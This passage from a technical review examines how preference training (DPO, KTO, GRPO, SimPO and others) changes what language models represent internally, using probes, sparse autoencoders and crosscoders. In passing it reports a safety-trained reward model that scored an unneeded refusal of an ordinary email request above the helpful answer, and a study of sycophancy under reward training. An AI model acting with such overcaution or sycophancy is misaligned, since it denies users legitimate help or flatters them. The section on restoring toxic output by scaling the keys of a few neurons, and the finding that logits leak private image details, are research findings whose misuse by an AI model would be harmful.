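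KTO's result is also harder to interpret because its probe may have used different pairs from the baseline's. Each method's probe took its pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the method, and KTO's version lists answers singly. This is less of a concern for GRPO, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its result stayed at the baseline.

The paper's appendix also describes the hidden states as coming from the last token of the prompt. That can't be right for these probes, because both answers share the same prompt, so every difference between their hidden states would be zero. The main text describes them as coming from the final token of each completed answer, which makes more sense.

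### Following one feature with a sparse autoencoder

A probe shows that a preference is readable but not which properties of the answers make it readable. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Movva and colleagues used to study preference data, can help identify those properties. SAEs are based on the idea that a model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so each coordinate mixes several features.

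An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error between x and x̂ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Sinha and colleagues used a version with about 64 active features per token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

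The researchers picked an "anchor" feature in each original model, starting from the one with the highest average activation, and used the original model's SAE to measure it after each type of training. ORPO lowered the anchor's activation in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3, and KTO made the activation more variable. The anchor remained the most active feature on average in all 18 trained models. Such a consistently active feature could easily represent something general about chat text, so its decline under ORPO is weak evidence about preferences.

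Sinha and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the preference-trained models and found that some reconstructed the hidden states much less accurately. On Llama, the original model's SAE explained 93.3% of the variance, and the KTO model's explained 70.5%. They attribute such drops to distortion from more aggressive objectives, but they trained the original model's SAE on layer 11 and the KTO model's on layer 24. On Qwen and SmolLM3, where the layers match, the results are nearly the same before and after KTO, at 94.1% and 93.8% for Qwen and 94.4% and 94.5% for SmolLM3.

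The SAE settings are also hard to reconcile with the results. The stated dictionary has 4,096 features, but the anchors for Llama, SmolLM3 and Qwen are numbered 15,132, 10,154 and 6,910. The stated budget of 200,000 tokens, in batches of 2,048, gives about 98 training steps, fewer than the 100 planned for learning-rate warm-up. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses 16,384 features for an 8B model, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests budgets of 5 million to 500 million tokens. In one set of the latter's results, SAEs recovered 99.5% of the model's language-modelling performance at the smallest budget and 99.7% at the largest. According to its subtitle, however, good performance of this kind doesn't guarantee that another SAE would find the same features.

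### Comparing feature directions with crosscoders

Two separately trained SAEs may divide up the same information differently, which makes it hard to match their features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for two models. Each feature has one direction for the original model and another for the trained model. Comparing the two directions of a numbered-list feature, for example, shows how training changed the way the model represents numbered lists.

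Sinha and colleagues averaged hidden states over three neighbouring layers and trained a crosscoder on each pair of original and trained models. They then compared the lengths and angles of every feature's two directions, d_orig and d_trained. The relative length is

ρ = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_orig‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

A ρ of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. If its direction vector is half as long after training as before, ρ is 0.33. The angle between the two vectors measures how far the feature's direction rotated.

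Most features survived all six methods. KTO and ORPO left the most features shared between the two models. Many of ORPO's shared features became weaker, while more of DPO's rotated. These changes aren't specific to preference training. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* found that deleting weights to shrink a model also rotates and weakens features. Sinha and colleagues follow that paper's scheme for classifying features.

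The category boundaries make some of these counts doubtful. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature was classed as belonging only to the trained model if ρ was above 0.5, so a direction that grew from length 1.00 to 1.02 would count as new. For ORPO on Llama, the boundary was 0.78, so the direction had to be about 3.6 times as long in the trained model. Fewer features would meet this higher threshold, which alone would make ORPO appear to share more features.

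About 94 to 97% of the crosscoders' features also never became active, which leaves roughly 1,100 of 24,576 in the DPO comparison on Llama. Sinha and colleagues had forced 6% of all features, or about 1,500, to be shared, which is more than the number that were active. If the active features came mainly from this group, the high rate of sharing would partly result from that constraint. For KTO and ORPO on Llama, the crosscoders explained only 71% and 69% of the original model's variance, below the researchers' minimum of 75%.

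### Where the explanations conflict with the settings

Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's high probe accuracy to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. KTO can reflect this by weighting undesirable answers more heavily than desirable ones. But in these experiments both kinds of answer had a weight of 1.0, so extra weight can't explain the result.

They attribute the lower accuracy after DPO and ORPO to optimising differences in log-probability between paired answers. SimPO also optimises these differences, but accuracy barely changed after SimPO training. They describe SimPO as improving the model iteratively, like PPO, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies it as an offline method, which learns from a fixed dataset without generating new answers during training. SimPO's loss formula supports that classification.

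Rotation alone doesn't explain DPO's lower accuracy either. If training rotates every hidden state by the same matrix R, rotating the probe's weights too gives the same scores, because (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x. The researchers trained a new probe for each model, so the new probe could learn the rotated direction. To lower accuracy, DPO would have to make preference features overlap more with other features or shrink relative to other variation. Weakening all features uniformly, which a simple reading of ORPO's result might suggest, wouldn't lower accuracy either.

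GRPO's higher accuracy has several possible causes. The paper points to how GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. But the run also had no KL penalty, so the model was freer to move away from its starting point. Repeating the run with several penalty strengths would help separate these explanations.

### Probe accuracy and MT-Bench scores

Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' own answers on MT-Bench, whose questions span eight categories, including mathematics and role-play. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers, and the table shows the average scores over 80 conversational turns.

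| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

On Llama, DPO and ORPO both lowered probe accuracy, but DPO raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, while ORPO lowered it to 2.12. The mismatch between probe accuracy and MT-Bench score is clearer on Qwen, where ORPO resulted in slightly higher probe accuracy than DPO (85.4% against 84.7%) but an MT-Bench score almost two points lower. KTO produced the largest gain in probe accuracy on every model but did not raise the MT-Bench score of any.

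The small differences in MT-Bench scores mean little. DPO's gain on Llama combines increases of 0.30 to 0.35 in five categories, no change in reasoning, and decreases of 0.40 in writing and 0.35 in role-play. If we treat the categories as a random sample, the standard error of the average change is about 0.12, as large as the gain. PPO and SimPO provide another rough guide to the noise, because their probe results on Llama are almost identical but their MT-Bench scores differ by 0.39. The researchers don't report repeated training runs or repeated judgements, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the judge.

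The drops in Llama's and Qwen's scores after ORPO are too large to dismiss as judging noise. The high learning rate and the lack of a reference model could each have contributed, so the drops don't show that ORPO damages models in general. The ORPO-trained Llama model scored 3.10 or less in every category, which suggests a general failure to write usable answers. A probe could miss such a failure because its inputs are answers that other models wrote.

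Probe accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a model writes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't causal, so the comparison doesn't rule out that preference information influences behaviour. UltraFeedback and MT-Bench also reward different things, so a model could get better at UltraFeedback's preferences without improving on MT-Bench.

Another limitation is that the probes used only one dataset. A LessWrong post, *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, tested a reward model that gives 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Only one of the 19 predicted human judgements above chance on HH-RLHF, while 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and HelpSteer2. The ranking of KTO and DPO could likewise reverse on another preference dataset.

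### How DPO reduces toxic output

An earlier case study looked inside a model for the mechanism behind a specific change in behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 with 355 million parameters. They focused on its MLP blocks, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately. For an input h, each neuron i in a block has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how active it is, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the hidden state:

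MLP(h) = Σᵢ g(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

The function g is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments and found the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Small changes throughout the network had shifted the hidden states away from the keys that activated those vectors. To test this account, the researchers made the keys of seven toxic neurons ten times longer. Performance on ordinary text stayed almost the same, but toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, so DPO had not removed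 the model's ability to write toxic text.

This experiment shows that a few neurons can bring toxicity back, but it doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making those neurons less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), with Lee as a co-author, tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They used activation patching, which replaces selected activations in one model with those from another. Setting 256 toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO produced only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

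The rest of the reduction came from small changes across the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52 to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced about 85 to 120% of DPO's reduction. This supports a distributed mechanism, but the four groups together contain more than half of the neurons, so the result doesn't narrow down where the change happens.

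Changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, in whichever direction lowered toxicity, reduced it at least as much as DPO in all four models, without any training. The models then reproduced Wikipedia text slightly less accurately. Many tiny activation changes can therefore have a large combined effect on behaviour.

Lee and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty causes DPO to spread its changes so thinly, but they didn't vary the penalty to check. Their results also suggest how DPO could change behaviour without affecting a preference probe. If training shifted all the hidden states by the same vector, the model could write quite different answers, but a probe trained on differences between hidden states would perform the same.

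### Compressing the reward model

The methods above train the model that writes the answers, but developers can also change what a reward model represents. *InfoRM* (2024) applied the information bottleneck to reward models, with the aim of removing information that doesn't help predict preferences. A reward model of this kind passes its hidden state through a compressed layer H before computing a score. Training then minimises

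preference loss + penalty × I(X; H)

where X is the prompt and answer. If length helps predict the labels only a little, a high enough penalty should make it cheaper to discard than to keep. The same applies to any useful feature whose contribution is too small to justify its cost.

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) trained reward models on safety preferences at several penalty strengths, then fitted SAEs to the hidden states just before and just after the bottleneck to see which features survived. The spurious features they tracked disappeared, while safety-relevant features survived but weakened. On RewardBench, standard reward models had a higher average score than the best compressed one.

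Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces models that specialise in judging safety and are worse at judging preferences in general. The narrow training data may explain much of this. A bottleneck keeps information that predicts the training labels, and information that distinguishes a good proof from a bad one does little to predict safety labels. A standard reward model can retain that information from pre-training because nothing in its training penalises keeping it. Training the compressed model on a broader mix of preferences would show how much of the decline comes from compression itself.

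Training a reward model specifically for safety can also worsen its judgements about ordinary requests. In an example from *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026), a reward model trained for harmlessness treated a request involving an email as a privacy violation and scored a refusal above the informative answer. People preferred the informative answer, as did a reward model trained for helpfulness.

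The weakening of safety features is harder to interpret than the lower RewardBench average. If two features both indicate a dangerous request, the bottleneck can weaken one without losing much information about danger. Some of the information behind spurious features may also remain after a 100% drop in those features, because an SAE with few active features may omit a faint signal. Training probes for length or formatting on both sides of the bottleneck would test more directly whether that information remains.

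## Whether unrewarded information is erased, ignored or given less variance

When a feature weakens after post-training, the model may have lost the information behind it, stopped using that information, or kept using it in a form that takes up less variance. These are hard to tell apart in ordinary models, because nobody can list exactly what information a preference label or a reward leaves out. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, got round this by training small networks on artificial sequences for which they could calculate it. (Weihan Li, the first author, is not the Li of the RankMe study.)

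Suppose a model is trained with a reward that depends only on whether its answer about exercise is correct. Before this training, the model tended to reply with a list if the user's message contained one, and with a paragraph otherwise. A correct list and a correct paragraph earn the same reward, so the format of the user's message is unrewarded information. Weihan Li and colleagues call such information erased if the hidden states no longer contain it, rerouted if the hidden states still contain it but the model's choices no longer depend on it, and rescaled if the choices still depend on it but it accounts for less of the hidden states' variance.

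### Sequences with a known irrelevant part

The sequences come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at random from each state. Someone who sees only the symbols can calculate how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities, called the belief state, contains all the information in past symbols that helps predict future ones.

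In the main experiment, the hidden state has a task part and a nuisance part, which change independently and have three possible values each. Each token combines one of three task symbols with one of two nuisance symbols, so there are six tokens. At random points, a query marker appears and the network has to pick a token. It earns a reward of 1 if the task symbol matches the hidden task value, regardless of the nuisance symbol, so two tokens are equally good for each task value. The pre-trained network, which serves as the reference model, chooses between them according to which nuisance symbol it predicts next.

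Some of the network's information about the nuisance part helps predict only tokens after the next one. Two of the three nuisance values each produce a different symbol 95% of the time, and the third produces either symbol equally often. If a network assigns equal probability to the first two values, or all probability to the third, the next nuisance symbol is equally likely to be either one. But if the first value's symbol then appears, the chance that it appears again at the following step is about 81% in the first case and 50% in the second. A network that discarded this difference would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well.

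Weihan Li and colleagues trained four-layer Transformers with 128-dimensional hidden states on such sequences until their loss was within 0.0005 nats of the lowest possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They then post-trained each network for 5,000 steps with several methods.

### Measuring decodability, use and variance

They measured three things at the query marker, each relative to the pre-trained network, so a value of 1 means no change.

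- Decodability is how well a linear probe recovers the nuisance part of the belief state from the hidden states. They trained a new probe for each network and tested it on other sequences.
- Use is how much the network's choice changes when only the nuisance symbols change. They built 16,384 pairs of sequences with the same task symbols and different nuisance symbols, then compared the log-probabilities the network gave to the possible answers after each. This alters the information directly, so it doesn't depend on a probe.
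- Variance share is the fraction of the hidden states' total variance that the nuisance part of the belief state accounts for.

### Why a change in variance doesn't show a loss of information

A short proof shows that information's share of the variance can change while its decodability and use stay the same. Let x be the hidden state at some layer and g(x) the output that the rest of the network computes from it. Let G be any invertible matrix, and let G⁻¹ be the matrix that undoes it.

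1. Replace the hidden state x with x′ = Gx, and replace the rest of the network with one that first applies G⁻¹. Its output is g(G⁻¹Gx) = g(x), so the network behaves exactly as before on every input.
2. Any linear probe w · x has a counterpart on the new hidden states with weights (G⁻¹)ᵀw, which gives the same scores. The best probe is therefore equally accurate before and after. Mutual information doesn't change either, because x and x′ determine each other.
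3. The covariance matrix changes from Σ to GΣGᵀ. By choosing G, one can turn it into any other covariance matrix of the same rank.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the second records the format of the user's message. Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 lowers its variance share from 50% to about 1% and the effective rank from 2 to 1.06. If the next layer multiplies that coordinate by 10, the model's answers don't change.

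Information loss can also raise the effective rank. If three directions have 90%, 5% and 5% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.48. Deleting the first direction leaves two with equal variance, which raises the effective rank to 2.

In an actual Transformer, normalisation layers rule out most exact rescalings of this kind, because they adjust the length of each hidden state. The researchers therefore treat variance share as a real property of a trained network, but one that must be measured separately from information. They also rescaled the nuisance part in their trained networks to a tenth of its size and compensated at the readout. This changed the nuisance part's variance share by a factor of 20 to 100 but did not change the probe or intervention results.

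The proof covers only probes that are free to use weights of any size. Many probes penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and these can fail to detect a small signal. When the researchers shrank the nuisance part to 3% of its original size, an unpenalised probe still explained 95.4% of its variance, but a penalised one explained only 13.9%.

Stretching some coordinates more than others also changes the hidden states' directions, so Conklin and colleagues' soft entropy estimates of preference information or complexity could change even when no information has been lost.

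### Why a KL anchor keeps the odds between equally rewarded answers

Under reinforcement learning with a KL anchor, the exact solution gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant. The constant is the same for two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

π_opt(a | x) / π_opt(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] · exp((r_a − r_b) / β)

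If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any value of β. For example, three answers might have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.623 |
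| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.169 |

A is three times as probable as B both before and after training. With β = 0.1, the probability of C falls almost to zero, and A and B have probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part depends on how much probability each reward level gets, and the other on how that probability is divided among the answers at each level. Moving probability from A to B doesn't increase the reward, so any division other than the reference model's adds to the penalty without benefit.

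This result also shows when a model has to keep using unrewarded information. Suppose the reference model prefers A to B by three to one after one message and B to A by three to one after another, while A and B earn the same reward after either message. The anchored solution keeps both ratios, so the trained model must still distinguish the two messages. It would not need to if the reference model had no preference between A and B after either message.

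The result requires the rewards to be exactly equal. Reward models give continuous scores, and with β = 0.05, a difference of only 0.1 between two scores multiplies the ratio by about 7.4. The result therefore applies more directly to pass-or-fail rewards, such as checks of mathematics answers, than to most preference training.

An anchor also can't add variety that the reference model lacks. If the reference model gives one correct answer 1,000 times the probability of another, so does the anchored solution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows more generally that with weak penalties and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network may be unable to represent the exact solution. In that case, a small β can favour concentrating on a few rewarded answers over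 staying close to the reference model.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such constraint. Its ideal solution copies the demonstrator who wrote the training answers. In the artificial sequences, the demonstrator knows the task value and always gives the same token for a given value. The labels therefore don't depend on the nuisance part, and a network that perfectly fits them ignores it.

### What happened under each training method

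The table gives results for the Transformers in the main experiment, as ratios to the pre-trained network's values. "RL" is reinforcement learning with the exact expected reward instead of sampled answers. The first two result columns separate nuisance information that helps predict the next token from nuisance information that matters only for later tokens.

| Training | Decodable: next token | Decodable: later tokens | Used | Variance share |
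|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| RL and GRPO at β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| GRPO and a similar method, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 50,000 steps with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| RL at β = 0.04, 50,000 steps with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

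In all of Weihan Li and colleagues' 5,000-step runs, the nuisance information that helps predict the next token remained almost fully decodable, although its share of the variance fell by as much as 97%. Across all their experiments, the share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and decodability stayed at or above 0.9 in 153 of those.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the network's use of the next-token information the most. In one version, the information was 0.98 times as decodable as before, but its effect on the network's choices fell to 0.15. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 reached almost the same reward (0.691 against 0.693) with no loss of use, so earning the reward didn't require the network to ignore the nuisance part. The fine-tuned network's ordinary next-token predictions still responded to the nuisance part, at 0.56 of the original strength.

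The experiment shows that under supervised fine-tuning, the training data determine how the model chooses among equally good answers. It doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning generally makes models ignore context, because the demonstrator's choice between correct answers never depended on context. People who write example answers often adapt their format to the user's message, so training on their answers would tend to preserve a model's use of context.

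With an anchor of at least 0.04, the trained networks came close to the predicted odds. For the two tokens in the most probable class, the researchers fitted a line relating the trained network's log-odds to the reference model's. The slope was between 0.93 and 1.02 for exact reinforcement learning, GRPO and DPO, where 1 means the odds are unchanged. The use figure was lower, at 0.78 to 0.92, although the exact solution would keep it at 1. This may be because the use figure also counts improbable tokens, and errors in those tokens' log-probabilities hardly affect the training objective.

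DPO's result depends on how the researchers generated its preference pairs. They simulated raters whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and depended only on the reward, so the raters had no preference between the two correct tokens. If real raters prefer lists among correct answers, their labels will reflect that preference, and DPO will change the odds between a correct list and a correct paragraph.

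With GRPO, networks stopped keeping the reference model's odds when the penalty weight β fell below a threshold between 0.003 and 0.02. Weihan Li and colleagues report that published training recipes have used values of 0.04 and 0.001, and that most current ones drop the penalty. The threshold comes from small networks on an artificial task, so it may differ for the language models trained with those recipes.

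### What it took to erase information

Information that matters only for later tokens declined in most runs, but some remained in every run after 5,000 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 300 steps. Under exact reinforcement learning with β = 0.04, the decline then stopped, and decodability was 0.95 after 50,000 steps. Without an anchor, decodability fell slowly from 0.77 to 0.63.

To test whether training could remove the information completely, the researchers added strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the learning rate of their other runs, a weight that the training objective doesn't support would shrink to about 22% of its size over 50,000 steps. Under supervised fine-tuning, decodability of the later-token information was 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. Decodability of the next-token information stayed at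 0.90, and in the anchored network, decodability of the later-token information was still 0.64. These figures come from single runs, but the gap between 0.001 and 0.64 is very large.

The experiments also included GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Unlike a Transformer, a GRU can't look back at earlier tokens, so it has to carry everything it will need in a single running state. After supervised fine-tuning, more than half of the later-token information was still decodable from the GRU's running state, but its effect on the GRU's later predictions was about 1% of what it had been. The GRU kept using nuisance information when that information was needed to work out the task value. For example, if each symbol shows only whether two hidden yes-or-no values match, the GRU has to know the first value to infer the second.

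### The cost of low variance to later training

Information with little variance may be fully decodable yet hard for further training to use. Weihan Li and colleagues froze each post-trained network, attached a new linear readout and trained it to predict the nuisance part. On the pre-trained networks, the readout took 154 to 244 steps to reach 95% of the attainable reward. After anchored training it took 233 to 432 steps, and after unanchored training at least 943. After supervised fine-tuning it did not reach that level within 2,000 steps.

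A readout trained by plain gradient descent learns slowly from a small feature. If a feature is ten times smaller, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect, and each step changes that weight by only a tenth as much, so learning takes roughly a hundred times as many steps. Once the variance of the nuisance part had fallen by a factor of 200, the readout learned no faster than on an untrained network, even though an unpenalised probe still recovered the information with an R² of 0.93.

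A developer who wants to restore a behaviour after post-training could therefore need a long retraining run even when a probe shows that the relevant information is intact. Lower variance alone could also have caused part of the small drops in probe accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found after DPO, if their probes penalised large weights or stopped training early.

Reusing an old probe can also make information look erased when it is still there. Anchored training at β = 0.04 rotated the directions that represent the nuisance part by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe trained on the original network then failed, but a new probe recovered the information.

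### Checks on Qwen models

Weihan Li and colleagues tested whether any of this holds in language models by adapting an experiment from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That study gave six open language models 20,000 tokens from hidden Markov models they had almost certainly never seen, written as letters such as "F Q V". The language models learned to predict the letters from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief state from their hidden states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the language models were using the represented belief to predict the letters.

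Weihan Li and colleagues ran the same test on the pre-trained and post-trained versions of three Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The peak R² for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. The peak R² for the part that matters only for later tokens changed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective rank of the later layers fell by 12 to 19%, but the variance share of the later-token part rose by 9 to 40%. So a lower effective rank didn't mean that these models had lost the information or given it less variance.

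They also trained two pre-trained Qwen models with GRPO on the main task, with six letters as the tokens and a reward for only the task part. With a β of 0.3 or more, the odds between equally rewarded letters returned to the reference model's within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, the log-odds first grew to six to nine times their original size. When the researchers continued one of these runs, the odds took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. A language model trained with a weak anchor (low β) for a normal length of time may therefore end far from the exact solution.

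A strong anchor can also hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several anchor strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 kept the model's solutions about as varied as before training, and at least one of eight attempts was correct 82.5% of the time. On MathIR, the same β gave a success rate of only 20.7%. A method that replayed verified solutions from earlier in training instead of using an anchor reached 81.6%.

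### Opposite behaviour without an anchor

Without an anchor, the small Transformers and the Qwen models both moved away from the reference model's odds and lost variety, but the small Transformers' choices came to depend less on the nuisance symbols, while Qwen's came to depend on them more. In the main experiment, the small Transformers ended up mostly choosing the same token for a given task value, whatever the nuisance symbols were. This happened in all 48 repeated runs. In Qwen, the log-odds grew to ten to twenty times their original size. If the reference model preferred one letter by three to one, a tenfold increase would make that preference 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one.

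We would expect the growth in Qwen if the model adjusted its answers to each prompt separately. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, an answer's logit (its score before the softmax) rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the three-answer example, the average reward is 0.4, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A and B have the same reward, but A gains faster because the model already writes it more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

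In a network that shares features across prompts, raising one token after some sequences can also raise it after others. In the small Transformers, this shared drift became larger than the separate adjustments before the reward levelled off. The token each network settled on depended almost entirely on the pre-trained network and hardly at all on random choices during post-training. The researchers report that they wrongly predicted growth in the odds for these networks, and that they don't know why such growth prevails in a pre-trained language model.

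These results conflict with part of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which argues that policy-gradient training without a KL penalty still ends up at the fully rewarded solution closest to the starting model. In the three-answer example, that solution gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.92 nats. Always answering A also earns the full reward, but its divergence is 1.20 nats. The unanchored networks moved towards this more distant kind of solution.

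The main experimental result in *RL's Razor* is more modest. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty damaged the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. The newer experiments don't contradict this result, because a model trained with reinforcement learning can stay closer to its starting point than a fine-tuned one without reaching the closest possible solution.

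Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the choice of labels can reverse the ranking. In a small image-classification task, a network fine-tuned on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Like the result with the demonstrator in the artificial sequences, this suggests that much of what people attribute to supervised fine-tuning comes from the answers it uses.

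### How far the artificial sequences carry over

None of the experiments by Weihan Li and colleagues use natural preference data. The network makes a single choice that doesn't affect its next input, whereas a chatbot's early words shape the rest of its answer. The language-model tests use only one model family and synthetic letters. All the probes are linear, so information that survived only in a nonlinear form would count as lost. The findings that information was retained are therefore more secure than the findings that it was erased.

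Real rewards are also rarely completely independent of any given feature. A preference label may depend only slightly on format, for example, and training would then put some pressure on the model to change how it uses format. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* studied the more natural behaviours of repetition and sycophancy in 23 models. It measured separately how often a model enters the internal states associated with a behaviour and how strongly those states affect its output. Reward-based training mainly changed these two quantities, which fits the idea that training often changes how a model uses information more than whether the information is present. But nobody can calculate what the reward leaves out for natural behaviours, so the study is a less direct test of that idea.

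### Unqueried information in the output layer

Information irrelevant to a model's answer can still reach its output layer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that process both pictures and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the hidden states and from the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

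The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The larger set of logits covers roughly 70 tokens, two for every layer of the model. In the last row, the probe received a token's logit only when it was among the 20 highest for that question, a limit that many commercial services also impose.

| What the probe could see | Colour of the object asked about | Its size | Average error in the number of other objects |
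|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Larger set of logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Larger set, only the top 20 visible | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |

The "Yes" and "No" logits contained little information about the scene, but with a few dozen more logits, probes could decode the object's colour as accurately as they could from the hidden states. They could also decode properties that the question hadn't mentioned, though less accurately than those it had. Probes given only the top 20 logits beat chance after training on as few as 100 questions. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model's logits might therefore learn private details of an image.

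A probe needs notably few logits to recover this information. Its presence in the full set of logits is unsurprising. A model computes its logits by multiplying the normalised final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. There are usually many more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the full set normally determines that hidden state exactly.

On the computer-generated scenes, probes using the "Yes" and "No" logits identified the type of noise in an image 37 to 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their squared error in estimating the noise level was only about 22% below the baseline. These results are weaker than Fedzechkina and colleagues' claim that even these two logits reveal the level and type of noise with high accuracy.

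The study compares no model before and after post-training and uses no preference labels, so it can't show how preference training affects what reaches the logits. It also leaves open whether the models used the extra information. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that properties such as an object's size or material don't in practice change the probability of "Yes" or "No". But they didn't edit those properties to check, and their breakdown shows that noise flipped the answers for some kinds of object more often than for others.

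## Whether preference information predicts performance across models

Training can make preferences easier to read from a model's hidden states without improving its answers. Researchers have to measure both in many models to find out whether they usually go together. Conklin and colleagues did this for 47 finished open-weight models from six families. They compared each of their information measures with the models' average score on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Preference information had the strongest correlation with the average score, at 0.76. A correlation that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but several other things could have produced it.

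### Comparing two rankings

All the correlations in this analysis are Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw values. One ranks the n models by preference information and again by average score, then takes the difference dᵢ between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on preference information and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the benchmarks. Four of the rank differences have size 1 and the other is 0, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

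Ranks suit preference information because its absolute values are hard to interpret. Multiplying every model's value by the same constant doesn't change their ranks, so dividing by log n doesn't affect the rank correlation. A distortion that is larger in some models than in others can still change the ranks.

| Measure | Correlation with average score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
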